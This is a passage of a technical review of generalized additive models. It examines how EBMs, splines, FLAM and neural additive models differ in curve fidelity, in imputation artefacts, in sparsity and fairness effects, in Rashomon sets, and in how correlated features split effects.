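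The shape functions for race also differed between models. The spline GAM and FLAM gave racial groups visibly different contributions, whereas a "best-first" variant of the EBM, which at each step updates whichever feature helps most, gave them almost the same contribution. This variant was as accurate as the others on COMPAS, although its average over the ten datasets was slightly lower, at 86.2%. The ordinary EBM also showed a difference between racial groups, so the contributions for race depend more on how many features a method uses than on whether its shape functions are stepped or smooth.

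Even methods from the same family can produce different shape functions. EBMs and boosted stumps both add up small trees, but some of the curves they produced differed enough to surprise the researchers.

### The drop at an oxygen ratio of 332

The clearest case for tree-based GAMs comes from the intensive-care dataset MIMIC-II, which includes the P/F ratio, a measure of how well a patient's lungs transfer oxygen from the air to the blood. Low values are dangerous. The EBM and FLAM curves both show a sharp drop in the risk of death at a ratio of 332.

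The value 332 is the mean ratio, not a point at which anything changes in the lungs. Hospitals often do not measure the ratio in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data replaced the missing values with the mean. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 60% of the patients had no measurement. It gives the mean as 323.6, so the data were probably prepared slightly differently for the two papers.

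The spline could not represent such a narrow drop, so its curve became distorted between 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk of patients in that range. The sharp drop describes the data correctly, because patients with this recorded value did die less often, but it misrepresents how risk depends on the lungs. A reader can at least see that the drop is odd, whereas the spline's distortion looks like an ordinary bend.

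The drop is also dangerous if nobody notices it. Chen and colleagues point out that some patients do have a measured ratio near 323, and the model underestimates their risk. Editing the curve cannot fix this, because healthy patients without a measurement and sicker patients with one share the same value. They recommend giving missing measurements their own code. They also designed an automatic check for abnormally sharp bends in a curve at the mean of a feature, which flagged 4 of the 13 continuous features in MIMIC-II. This check only works with a fitting method that can produce spikes.

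The same flexibility can be a drawback. When the researchers filled in missing values with predictions from more advanced methods, the EBM's curve for urea developed many small spikes. They say a smooth spline would have avoided these.

Sometimes changing the fitting method would not correct a misleading curve. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had no recorded heart rate, and the dataset coded the missing values as zero. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125, which includes the entire normal range, but the EBM had a flat stretch there that added 0.22 to the risk score. Most patients with normal heart rates were coded as zero, where the curve was at −0.04. Chen and colleagues expect random forests and neural networks to make similar predictions in the gap, because most methods interpolate between the regions where they have data. Agreement between methods is therefore not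 enough to show that a curve is right.

### The dips in the blood-pressure curve

In a less convincing case, also from MIMIC-II, the tree-based curves for systolic blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225, while the spline and FLAM curves did not. Chang and colleagues read the dips as likely signs of treatment, reasoning that doctors intervene more aggressively once a patient's blood pressure passes a round number. They counted the dips as a success for trees.

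Their own simulation gives a reason for doubt. They fitted a spline GAM to the real data, used its predictions to generate new outcomes, and fitted all the methods to those outcomes. The true blood-pressure curve was therefore smooth, but the tree-based GAMs' curves still jumped at 225 and dropped at 175. The simulation kept the patients' real blood pressures, so any values that were rare in the real data were also rare in the simulation. That may be why the false jumps appeared in the same places as the original ones.

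This shows that a tree-based GAM can produce dips at 175 and 225 with or without treatment thresholds. The dips in the real data could still reflect such thresholds, but their presence is weak evidence. Their size might be more informative. One could simulate hundreds of datasets from the smooth curve, measure the dip at 175 in each, and check whether the dip in the real data is deeper than nearly all of them. The paper reports no such comparison. It also does not mention a false dip at 200, so the doubt applies most directly to the dips at 175 and 225.

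In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) extended the idea of treatment thresholds with a statistical test for jumps in tree-based curves. The test replaces a jump with a straight line between the neighbouring steps and compares the probability of the observed outcomes under the two curves. Refitting the model to bootstrap samples gives a confidence interval for the difference.

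The test favours jumps because it evaluates each one on the same outcomes used to fit it. Bootstrap samples do not remove this advantage, since the same method with the same preferences fits all of them. Measuring the false-alarm rate would require running the test on data from smooth curves, and the main text reports no such rate. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent jumps may reflect sparse data. But they write that their GAMs allow "risk curves of any shape without any implicit preferences", which is hard to reconcile with the 2021 simulation that Lengerich and Caruana co-authored.

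The paper's best evidence comes from treatment records. In three versions of the MIMIC data, risk fell once blood sodium passed 150, and records from the newest version show that patients received more water and electrolytes at those levels. The fitting method never used these records, so it cannot have created the pattern in them. However, the paper's blood-pressure example is a jump at 80 in pneumonia patients, so the dips at 175, 200 and 225 still lack this kind of support.

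### Tests with known curves

Nobody knows the true curves behind a real dataset, so Chang and colleagues extended the simulation into a general test of fidelity:

1. Keep the features of a real dataset and fit a GAM to the real outcomes. Treat its curves as the truth.
2. Generate new outcomes from this model's predictions.
3. Fit each method to the new outcomes and add up the absolute differences between its curves and the true ones.
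4. Rescale the totals so that the best method gets 100 and the worst gets 0.
5. Repeat with five different models as the source of the truth: an EBM, boosted stumps, a spline GAM, FLAM and logistic regression.
6. Record each method's lowest score across the five.

The last step is needed because methods best recover the kind of curve they produce. On blood pressure, a spline GAM did well when a spline had generated the outcomes and poorly when FLAM had, and the reverse was true of FLAM. An analyst with real data does not know which case applies, so the lowest score shows how badly a method can do if its assumptions about the curve are wrong.

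Eight methods took part, on six of the ten datasets. These are the worst-case scores of the four most accurate types:

| Dataset | FLAM | Boosted stumps | EBM | Spline GAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 22.9 | 30.3 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Customer churn | 20.3 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Heart disease | 86.9 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 69.7 |
| MIMIC-II | 62.9 | 73.9 | 61.2 | 72.7 |
| MIMIC-III | 65.2 | 70.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 |
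| Pneumonia | 64.4 | 60.2 | 40.0 | 3.6 |
| Average | 53.8 | 52.2 | 38.1 | 35.1 |

A score of 0 means that the method was the worst of the eight for at least one source of truth, though its curves may still have resembled the truth. The scores are relative, so adding or removing a method could change them. Plain logistic regression scored highest on the breast cancer dataset, with 42.5.

The researchers also estimated fidelity on the real outcomes, using statistical bias as a proxy. They trained five models on random halves of the training data, averaged their predictions, and measured the error of the average. Averaging removes much of the variance, so the remaining error is mostly bias and noise. Boosted stumps had the lowest bias, followed by FLAM, while EBMs and spline GAMs had more. Because this proxy measures only prediction error, it cannot detect errors in two curves that cancel out.

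### Do the results favour tree-based GAMs?

Chang and colleagues conclude that tree-based GAMs appear to be the most trustworthy. Their fidelity scores support this for boosted stumps but hardly for EBMs, the most widely used tree-based GAMs. FLAM, which does not use trees, had the highest average. EBMs averaged only three points higher than spline GAMs, and that lead comes entirely from the pneumonia dataset. Without it, splines would average 41.4 and EBMs 37.7. Splines scored higher on four of the six datasets, including MIMIC-II, the source of the oxygen and blood-pressure examples.

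The recommendation rests on a broader scorecard, which ranks five methods on six criteria and adds up the ranks. The criteria are accuracy, the use of many features, low bias, worst-case fidelity, how reliably high accuracy goes with high fidelity, and the detection of anomalies. Lower totals are better, and the choice of criteria decides the winner:

| Criteria counted | EBM | Boosted stumps | FLAM | Spline GAM | Logistic regression |
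|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 12.5 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 25.5 |
| All except the use of many features | 11.5 | 9 | 12 | 19.5 | 23 |
| Only low bias and worst-case fidelity | 7 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 10 |

EBMs rank first only if using many features counts as an advantage, which is debatable. They tie with splines on the two direct measures of fidelity. The ranking for anomaly detection also depends heavily on the oxygen and blood-pressure examples, and only the oxygen example is well supported.

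Splines did worst when fidelity was compared with accuracy. Their fidelity rank was on average 1.22 places worse than their accuracy rank, compared with 0.47 for EBMs. This is a reason for caution when choosing a spline GAM for its accuracy alone. But three of the five sources of ground truth produce curves with steps, so the average gives stepped curves more weight than smooth ones. The researchers also left out the small datasets common in spline research, where they acknowledge smoothing might help.

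Rich Caruana, one of the paper's authors, co-developed EBMs, which is a reason to check the recommendation against the numbers, though the paper itself reports the figures that count against EBMs. The oxygen example supports the narrower conclusion that an analyst looking for errors in a dataset should use a method that can produce jumps. A second model with different inductive biases is more useful than a better score for the first model when deciding whether a particular jump is real.

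### Later comparisons

Comparisons since 2021 have mostly measured accuracy or used easier simulations. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a benchmark of seven types of GAM on 20 datasets, whose results challenged the idea that interpretable models have to predict less well. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) describes tree-based curves as more flexible and accurate than splines. Greater flexibility and accuracy do not guarantee that the curves are faithful to the data.

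Some newer studies compare fitted curves with known ones. In *neuralGAM*'s simulation, which had two curved effects and one straight one, a neural GAM and a spline-based model both recovered all three. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) reports that a NAM recovered the true pattern when the simulated data were additive. These results are reassuring about simple cases, but they do not test what happens when the true curves differ from the shapes a method tends to produce.

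On real data, a more detailed shape function can look more accurate without being so. *ProtoNAM* (2024) plots the effect of longitude on Californian house prices and argues that its neural method shows a pattern that is less obvious with an EBM and hardly visible with a NAM. The true curve is unknown, so the plots alone cannot show whether the extra detail is real or an artefact.

The theory for EBMs does not answer this question either, because the error rate that Fang and colleagues proved for their modified EBM applies only to true curves of limited steepness, and a sudden drop like the one at 332 breaks that condition. The worst-case scores from 2021 therefore remain the most direct evidence on how methods compare when the true curves differ from the shapes the methods tend to produce. Those scores may be out of date for EBMs, whose default fitting procedure has changed since then.

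### Inspecting many good models

An analyst can examine all the models that fit almost equally well instead of looking for the best method. These models form the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a class whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that one GAM in the set may use few features with complicated curves, while another may use more features with simpler ones.

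Zhong, Chen and colleagues, in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, found a way to approximate this set for GAMs whose curves consist of a few steps. Their loss is the log loss plus a penalty on the heights of the steps and another on their number. In most of their experiments, a model belonged to the set if its loss was at most 1% above the minimum. The method works as follows:

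1. Fit one sparse GAM and keep the edges of its steps fixed. The model is now just a list of heights, ω.
2. Find the heights ω* with the lowest loss, L*, and measure how steeply the loss rises around them. This gives a matrix H of second derivatives, and the loss is roughly L* + ½(ω − ω*)ᵀH(ω − ω*).
3. Setting a limit on this expression defines an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each height. For squared error the shape is exact, as *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) shows. For log loss it is an approximation.
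4. Adjust the ellipsoid by gradient descent to make it as large as possible while nearly all the models inside it stay within the loss limit.
5. To cover models with fewer steps, force neighbouring steps to have the same height. This cuts a slice through the ellipsoid, and the slice is another ellipsoid. Computing it takes less than a thousandth of a second, compared with about five minutes or more for starting again.

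The ellipsoid is long in directions that the data barely constrain. For example, consider a model with a log loss of 0.3 and a typical risk of 12%, where only the height of one step changes. If the step contains 60% of the patients, a 1% margin lets its height move by about 0.3 in either direction. If it contains 3 of 24,508 patients, the same formula gives about 22, which is too large for the approximation to hold, and the height is practically unconstrained.

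The researchers can use the ellipsoid to estimate how important a feature could be, measured by the average absolute height of its curve. In a diabetes dataset of 768 women, glucose was important even in the model that relied on it least. They can also check whether any good model has a curve that only falls. The best model's curve for blood pressure jumped near 60, and the search found a steadily falling alternative in 0.04 seconds. A user can also draw a curve and get the nearest one in the set. Two hand-drawn curves without the jump fell outside the set, and the nearest curves in the set each kept a small rise.

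This approach explores more models than retraining does. When Zhong and colleagues refitted GAMs to bootstrap samples, the resulting models were often too similar to reveal the shape of the Rashomon set. Changing a method's settings can also miss part of the set, as *CASHomon Sets* (2026) illustrates with a small regression problem.

### What a Rashomon set can settle

Zhong and colleagues also examined the drop in the oxygen curve, which was at about 330 in their model. Of 10,000 models sampled from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had a drop there, and some of the others had an upward jump. According to the paper, the step contained only 0.012% of the patients, about three people, so its height hardly affected the loss.

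This is hard to reconcile with the earlier account, in which 60% of the patients shared the imputed value. A step containing that many patients could not move far, so a deep drop there would appear in almost every good model. The paper's appendix attributes the jump to mean imputation, and Zhi Chen and Cynthia Rudin co-wrote both this paper and the one that gives the 60% figure. Perhaps the narrow step was next to the imputed value rather than containing it, or the data were prepared differently. Whatever the reason, the 7,012 models are not good evidence about whether the imputation drop is real. Anyone repeating the analysis should first count the patients in the step.

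The 70% is a share of the ellipsoid's volume, not the probability that the drop exists. In many dimensions, most of an ellipsoid's volume lies near its surface. With 40 heights, half of the models sampled uniformly from an ellipsoid have more than 96% of the permitted extra loss, so the sample consists mostly of models that barely qualify.

The margin is also a convention. With a log loss of 0.3, a 1% margin lets the total log-likelihood fall by about 74 for 24,508 patients, but by only 2.3 for 768. A standard 95% confidence region for 40 heights would allow a fall of about 28 in both cases. The Rashomon set would thus include models that there is good reason to reject on the larger dataset, and leave out models that cannot be ruled out on the smaller one. Models within the margin may also differ in how well they predict new cases. At 1%, the average AUC fell only from 0.803 to 0.802 on MIMIC-II,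 but from 0.748 to 0.742 on COMPAS.

Within these limits, a Rashomon set is a good way to check whether a jump depends on which good model the software happened to return. If some good models lack the jump, the data do not require it in models of that class. A jump that appears in all of them could still come from the choice of steps, an omitted interaction or an accident in the sample, because all members of the set share these. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) makes the related point that predictions can also be arbitrary because of the training data or the learning procedure.

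Zhang and colleagues think giving experts several good models to choose from is currently the best compromise. But experts may choose differently. In the study by Hegselmann and colleagues, doctors agreed no more than expected by chance on which functions to keep. A doctor who picks a steadily rising risk curve because it fits medical knowledge may also get a safer model, but cannot then cite the curve as evidence that the risk rises steadily.

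## How the number of features affects what can be read

Comparing several good models, or checking even one, takes longer the more curves there are. Modellers therefore often aim for a sparse GAM, a word they use for different things:

- The model may rely on few of the available features and leave the other curves flat at zero. This is feature sparsity.
- Each curve may have few steps or bends, although a model with 40 simple curves is still a lot to read.
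- The model may have few pair functions. The 46 features of the pneumonia model form 1,035 possible pairs, of which the published model used ten.

Lenders often want GAMs with few features and with curves that have few steps. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) describes sparse GAMs with stepped curves as the most common models for financial risk scoring.

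### Five curves and five hundred

A single curve is no harder to read when the model has 500 of them, but a reader needs all 500 to work out the model's prediction for one person or to find which features affect that prediction most.

If a reader rounds each curve's height to the nearest 0.1, the errors typically add up to about 0.06 with five curves, which hardly matters. With 500 curves, they add up to about 0.65, enough to nearly double or halve the odds.

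Small contributions add up too. Suppose that five of the 500 curves each contribute about 0.5 to a typical person's score, up or down, and the other 495 contribute about 0.05 each. The 495 would look almost flat on a page of plots, but if the contributions are unrelated, they typically add up to about 1.1, as much as the five large ones. Someone who studied only the five tallest curves therefore couldn't predict the score accurately.

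### Readers with two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the effect of model size in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Within each group, some saw the coefficients and others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models' predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were the same for all but one of the test apartments.

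People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at guessing what the model would predict, while those who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, behind even those who saw none. The six extra features almost never changed the rounded prediction, so people who saw them would have done better to ignore them.

Understanding the small model did not lead to better decisions. Participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the predictions, but those who saw the small model's two coefficients followed it no more closely than those who had the eight-feature model without its coefficients. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom and so badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than those who could not. The difference essentially disappeared when the researchers added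 a note that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself.

These experiments used linear models, so they are only indirect evidence about GAMs. With a GAM, people can read a feature's contribution from a curve instead of multiplying the feature's value by a coefficient, but a curve has more detail than a coefficient. The effect of the number of features may also depend on the task. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to tell which model was more accurate. A GAM with fewer features is therefore probably easier to simulate, but there is little reason to expect its readers to catch more errors.

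### How to fit a sparse GAM

One approach penalises whole curves. The fitting procedure minimises

loss + λ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖

where wⱼ is the list of all the weights behind curve j, and ‖wⱼ‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of squares. Moving a curve away from zero costs λ per unit of length from the start, so the curve stays exactly at zero unless it reduces the loss faster than that. A squared penalty would cost almost nothing near zero and would leave most curves slightly bent.

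The unsquared penalty has a sharp corner at zero, which ordinary gradient descent handles badly. *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025) avoids the corner in NAMs by multiplying the first-layer weights of each feature by extra "gate" factors. In the simplest version, w = sv, where s is a single gate and v is a list of weights. A smooth penalty of (‖v‖² + s²)/2 has the same effect as the sharp one, because its smallest value for a given w is exactly ‖w‖. In a simulation, the method removed irrelevant shape functions and kept the informative ones.

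Another approach, used in FLAM, is to penalise steps. A centred curve without steps is zero everywhere, so a strong enough penalty also removes features. But the penalty does not directly control the number of features, because ten steps can form one jagged curve or ten curves with one step each. In spline GAMs, the modeller can also make a term a straight line or limit the number of basis functions in its spline, as *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (2026) describes.

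Simplifying the display instead of the model is riskier, because the reader then has only an approximation of the model. A GAM in *Agentic-imodels* (2026) prints a curve as a single coefficient if a straight line explains more than 90% of its variance and the feature is important enough. A curve whose slope doubles halfway along an evenly spread feature would pass the variance test, since a straight line explains 97% of its variance. In another example from the same paper, the display gives one feature a constant slope of 1.54, while a hidden EBM has learned a threshold.

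### Ten curves for a DNA sequence

Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), in *SeqMaestro*, use small models to look for patterns in DNA and RNA. Their software can start with thousands of candidate features, such as the letter at a certain position or the number of times a short sequence occurs. It then reduces each model to ten:

1. Fit the model and rank the features by importance.
2. Remove all features with zero importance. If there are none, remove the weakest quarter, or only the weakest feature once 30 or fewer remain.
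3. Refit and repeat until ten are left.

The GAMs are EBMs without pair functions, so ten curves show the entire model. The best ten-feature models, some of which are linear models or decision trees, matched or beat a convolutional neural network on five of seven datasets. But using only ten features can lower performance. In a task of distinguishing brain DNA from limb DNA using the outputs of another AI system, the AUC was 0.888 with ten features and 0.949 with all 1,617.

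Ten curves can also contain fewer than ten separate findings. In a GAM of how cells edit RNA, five of the ten features measured the same property over overlapping stretches of the sequence, 30 to 100 letters long. Like the curves for the Glasgow Coma Scale, these five need to be read together. Other features are small formulas, such as the count of one letter pair before a gene segment minus the count of another pair after it. Each formula may combine information that would otherwise take several curves to show, so there may be more to understand than the number of curves suggests.

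The procedure would return ten features even if the outcomes were random. To check for this, Saveliev and colleagues repeat the selection on 100 random halves of the data and count how often each feature survives. If a run selects q of p candidates on average, and the researchers keep features chosen in at least a share τ of the runs, then the expected number of kept features that are no better than a random pick is at most

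q² / ((2τ − 1)p)

When ten features are selected from 404 candidates with a stability threshold of 90%, the upper bound on the expected number of false selections is 0.31. With only 20 candidates, the bound rises to 6.25, which is too high to be useful. In one task, models restricted to single positions in the sequence still produced lists of ten features, but their AUC was only 0.64 and none of the features was stable.

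### Choosing curves during training

Eliminating features one by one is slow for neural networks. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* instead selects features during training. The modeller sets the number of curves, say 50, and a small network learns each one. At first, each network receives a weighted mixture of all the features, and training adjusts both the weights and the network. A "temperature" setting gradually forces nearly all the weight onto one feature. After 4,000 iterations, the algorithm fixes that feature and continues to train the curve.

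The paper compares the accuracy of these models with that of an ordinary NAM:

| Dataset | Available features | NAM with all curves | 500 curves | 50 curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of clothing | 784 | 86.3% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| Epsilon | 2,000 | 89.5% | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| Guillermo | 4,296 | 77.1% | 78.0% | 75.5% |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 5,000 | 97.2% | 96.8% | 94.4% |

Choosing features during training usually works better than choosing them beforehand. On the clothing images, a NAM limited to the 50 pixels with the strongest individual relationship to the outcome was only 56.7% accurate, probably because many of those pixels carry the same information. But the models that kept their accuracy had 500 curves, which saves computation but is still too many to make the whole model readable. With 50 curves, accuracy fell by about two to five percentage points on these datasets.

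### Simple shapes for pairs of features

*BAM* builds the entire model from pair functions, each restricted to a single smooth hill or valley over two features, with a centre, height, tilt and adjustable widths. In an example with three components, the score for one *Titanic* passenger is −0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 = −1.92, a survival probability of about 13%. Nearly all of the score comes from the second component, a valley for adults in third class.

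On bicycle rentals, where features interact strongly, 15 components had an error of 66.0, compared with 99.8 for an EBM with 13 curves and no pairs. An EBM with pairs had the lowest error of the three, 49.4, but its default setting allows 65 heat maps in addition to the 13 curves. On California house prices, the 15 components had an error of 0.589, higher than the 0.550 of an EBM with only eight curves.

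The components overlap, so reading one alone can mislead. In the *Titanic* model, one hill raises the score of women in first class and another gives an extra boost to women travelling without siblings or a spouse, so no single plot shows the full effect of being a woman. Training results also depend on the random starting point, and the paper keeps the best of ten attempts. It does not settle whether different sets of hills could fit equally well.

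### What a sparse model can hide

Chang and colleagues argue that feature sparsity can conceal what a model has learned. Their greedy "best-first" EBM had nearly flat curves for race and sex on both COMPAS and Adult, the census income data, unlike the ordinary, cyclic EBM. The two models had similar AUCs on Adult (92.8% for the greedy EBM and 93.0% for the cyclic EBM).

The greedy model gives different racial groups nearly the same contribution for race. Someone who saw only this model could not infer from this that its predictions or the data contain no racial differences, because correlated features can carry the effect of race instead.

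Chang and colleagues define feature density to measure how much a model depends on a few features. They start with only the intercept and restore the fitted curves one at a time, always choosing the curve that most reduces the validation error. They record the test error after each addition, rescale it so that it starts at 100 and ends at 0, and take the average height of the resulting line. For example, the density is 50 if four curves bring the error down to 75, 50, 25 and 0, and 30 if they bring it down to 40, 20, 10 and 0.

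Density averaged 20.4 over ten datasets for the cyclic EBM, 19.3 for spline GAMs, 17.2 for FLAM and 16.2 for the greedy EBM, so even the dense models get most of their accuracy from a few curves. On COMPAS, where the race curve nearly vanished, the two EBMs scored 18.3 and 17.0, a small gap for such a visible difference. Density is a weak measure of such differences because losing a curve that matters only to a small group barely changes the total error. Density also differs from the number of plots to read, since a model with 46 curves can have a low density if 40 of them are nearly flat.

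### Who loses accuracy

The researchers also measured the log loss for each group. As a further test, they removed race from the cyclic EBM and trained it again. The last two columns give the change relative to the full cyclic EBM:

| Group | People | Loss, cyclic EBM | Greedy EBM | Cyclic EBM without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, everyone | 6,172 | 0.586 | +0.49% | +0.10% |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | +0.72% | +0.06% |
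| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | −0.02% | −0.01% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | +6.48% | +6.08% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | −2.26% | +1.39% |
| Adult, everyone | 32,561 | 0.265 | +5.27% | +0.15% |
| White | 27,816 | 0.277 | +5.17% | +0.02% |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 311 | 0.204 | +7.13% | +5.61% |
| Other race | 271 | 0.137 | +19.05% | +1.04% |
| Men | 21,790 | 0.321 | +4.78% | +0.12% |
| Women | 10,771 | 0.152 | +7.39% | +0.26% |

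Chang and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unfair to minorities, but their evidence comes from very few people. The greedy model's 6.48% higher loss for Asian defendants is an increase of 0.03 per person, or 0.93 in total for 31 people. A single defendant could account for nearly all of it, if the greedy model gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.2 and the cyclic model gave it 0.5. The evidence may be even weaker, because each test set had 15% of the data and so would contain about five Asian defendants and one or two Native Americans. The lower loss for the 11 Native Americans also doesn't show that greedy fitting helps them.

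The evidence from larger groups is better but fits the argument less well. Black defendants are the largest group in COMPAS, so rarity cannot be why they lost more accuracy than white defendants. The missing race effect cannot explain much of their drop in accuracy either, because removing race from the cyclic model raised their loss by only 0.06%. It also explains little of the result for the "other race" group in Adult, whose loss rose by 19.05% under greedy fitting but by 1.04% when race was removed.

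On Adult, the greedy model was worse for every group. Percentage increases make the harm look larger than it was for groups that started with a low loss. Women's loss rose by a larger percentage than men's, but by a smaller absolute amount (0.011 versus 0.015).

The most convincing result comes from removing sex from the cyclic EBM on Adult while keeping the rest of the method the same. Loss rose by 5.78% for women and 1.54% for men, and the absolute increase was also larger for women (about 0.009 compared with 0.005). The data include more than 10,000 women, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Leaving out a feature can therefore increase loss more for one group than another. These experiments do not establish that greedy fitting generally harms small groups, but an auditor looking for bias still has good reason to start with a model that uses many features and to compare predictions for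 each group directly instead of relying on the race curve.

### Questions for a computer

A computer can search through far more curves than a person can read. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) determines which questions about a plain GAM's predictions a computer can answer efficiently. A question is easy if some method can answer it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, and hard if no such method exists, assuming standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

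One easy question is which features are enough to guarantee a decision. Suppose a model predicts "yes" whenever the score is at least 0, and a patient scores +1.0. For each feature, the computer finds how far the patient's contribution could fall if that feature took its worst value:

| Feature | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|
| Age | 1.5 |
| Blood pressure | 0.6 |
| Temperature | 0.3 |
| Sodium | 0.2 |

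If only age stays fixed, the other features could lower the score by 1.1, to −0.1, and change the decision. If age and blood pressure both stay fixed, the score cannot fall below +0.5. No single feature is enough, so these two are the smallest set that guarantees a "yes". The same list also shows the smallest change that could reverse the decision, which is to change age alone. With 500 features, the computer only has to sort a longer list.

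The method depends on finding the lowest point of each curve. This is easy if a feature has only a few possible values, because the computer can try them all, and for splines there is a formula. In a NAM with continuous inputs it can be hard, because the number of bends in a network's curve can grow exponentially with its depth. The main results are:

| Question | Any GAM, few values per feature | Spline GAM, continuous features | NAM, continuous features |
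|---|---|---|---|
| Which is the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| How few features must change to reverse it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Is there a feature that never affects any decision? | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| If some features stay fixed, how often does the decision stay the same? | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| What are the Shapley values of a yes/no decision? | Hard | Hard | Hard |
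| What are the Shapley values of a numerical prediction? | Easy | Easy | Hard |

For features that take whole-number values over a wide range, the answers are the same as for continuous ones, except that finding irrelevant features becomes hard for splines too.

Bassan and colleagues give EBMs the same ratings as NAMs, which is hard to reconcile with how ordinary EBMs work. An EBM's shape function for a feature is a sum of trees that use only that feature, so it can change height only where one of the trees splits, and a computer can list those points. EBM software also sorts each feature's values into a limited number of bins, so in practice the first column applies.

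The paper calculates Shapley values as if the features were independent. For a numerical prediction, these values are then the heights of the centred curves. For a yes/no decision, a feature can change the outcome only when the other features bring the score close enough to the threshold, so calculating its Shapley value requires accounting for combinations of the other features. An analyst can avoid this by explaining the log-odds score instead of the decision.

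Whether a feature is irrelevant can also depend on how the other features combine. If the other features always bring the score to −1 or +1 and the decision threshold is 0, a feature that adds 0 or 0.5 never changes a decision, even though its curve is not flat. With 100 yes/no features, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to rule out.

Rounding makes some of the hard questions manageable. If every feature has only a few values and the modeller rounds contributions to, say, 0.01, many combinations of values give the same total. A computer can then add one feature at a time and count the combinations that give each total, without listing them. These counts are enough to calculate how often a decision stays the same and the Shapley values of yes/no decisions.

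Having few features helps even more, because "hard" describes how the work grows with the size of the model. Ten yes/no features have only 1,024 combinations, so a computer can answer every question in the table by trying them all.

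## How correlated features share and hide effects

A model with only two curves can still mislead if its two features carry the same information. The data then reveal what the features do together, but little about what each one contributes. Statisticians use three terms for this kind of overlap:

- Correlation measures how closely two features follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1.
- Multicollinearity means that one feature is close to a weighted sum of the others, as a total score is when its components are also in the model.
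- Concurvity means that some function of one feature is close to a sum of functions of the others. Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani introduced the term in 1989.

A table of correlations can fail to show concurvity at all. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a random number Z, drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, and its absolute value |Z|. The two have zero correlation because |Z| is high at both ends of Z's range, yet Z determines |Z| exactly. A GAM can therefore use a V-shaped curve for Z in place of |Z|.

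### Why the curves stop being unique

Suppose that for feature i there are functions such that, for nearly everyone in the data,

hᵢ(xᵢ) ≈ the sum of hⱼ(xⱼ) over the other features

If we add Δhᵢ to the curve for feature i in any fitted GAM and subtract Δhⱼ from the curve for every other feature j, the score changes by Δ times the gap between hᵢ and the sum of the other hⱼ. If the gap is typically 0.02, Δ = 5 changes the curves by five times the h functions but the scores by only about 0.1. If the gap is zero, the predictions stay the same for any Δ. Centring the curves doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the h functions can be centred too.

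The extreme case is a model that contains the same feature twice, such as temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. If the correct total contribution is f, one curve can be f + q and the other −q, for any function q. The Celsius curve could therefore fall as temperature rises, even though the predicted risk increases.

How the effect is split between two correlated features depends on the fitting method. Backfitting with a flexible smoother assigns nearly all of the effect to the feature it fits first, because little is left in the residuals for the other. An EBM alternates between the two in tiny steps, so it splits the effect about evenly. In a NAM, the split can depend on the random starting weights.

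Even an equal split can hide an important feature. If five measurements of kidney function carry the same information and their joint curve would have a typical height of 1.0, each may get a height of 0.2. A feature that appears only once, with a height of 0.4, would rank above all five. An analyst who removed the kidney measurements one at a time would also find that none of them mattered.

### How correlation inflates standard errors

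Real features are rarely identical, so with enough data one can usually separate their effects. The linear case shows how much is enough. For two features with correlation r, each with a straight line as its curve, the variance of each slope is

σ² / (n s² (1 − r²))

where σ² is the variance of the noise, n the number of cases and s² the variance of the feature. Correlation enters only through 1/(1 − r²), which statisticians call the variance inflation factor. With more features, according to *Collinearity*, the factors are the diagonal elements of the inverse of the correlation matrix. The standard error grows by the square root of the factor. The table measures both features in standard deviations and sets the standard error of one slope to 1 when r = 0:

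| Correlation | Standard error of each slope | Standard error of the two slopes added together | Data needed to make up for the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 1 × |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.6 × |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.03 | 5.3 × |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 1.00 | 50 × |

As the correlation r between two features rises, their separate slopes become less certain, but the sum of the slopes becomes more certain. This sum is the effect of raising both features by one standard deviation, and correlated features usually rise and fall together. The errors in the two slopes have a correlation of −r, so when r is high, an overestimate of one nearly always comes with an underestimate of the other. Retraining can therefore move a model's curves a long way without changing its predictions.

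### Measuring concurvity

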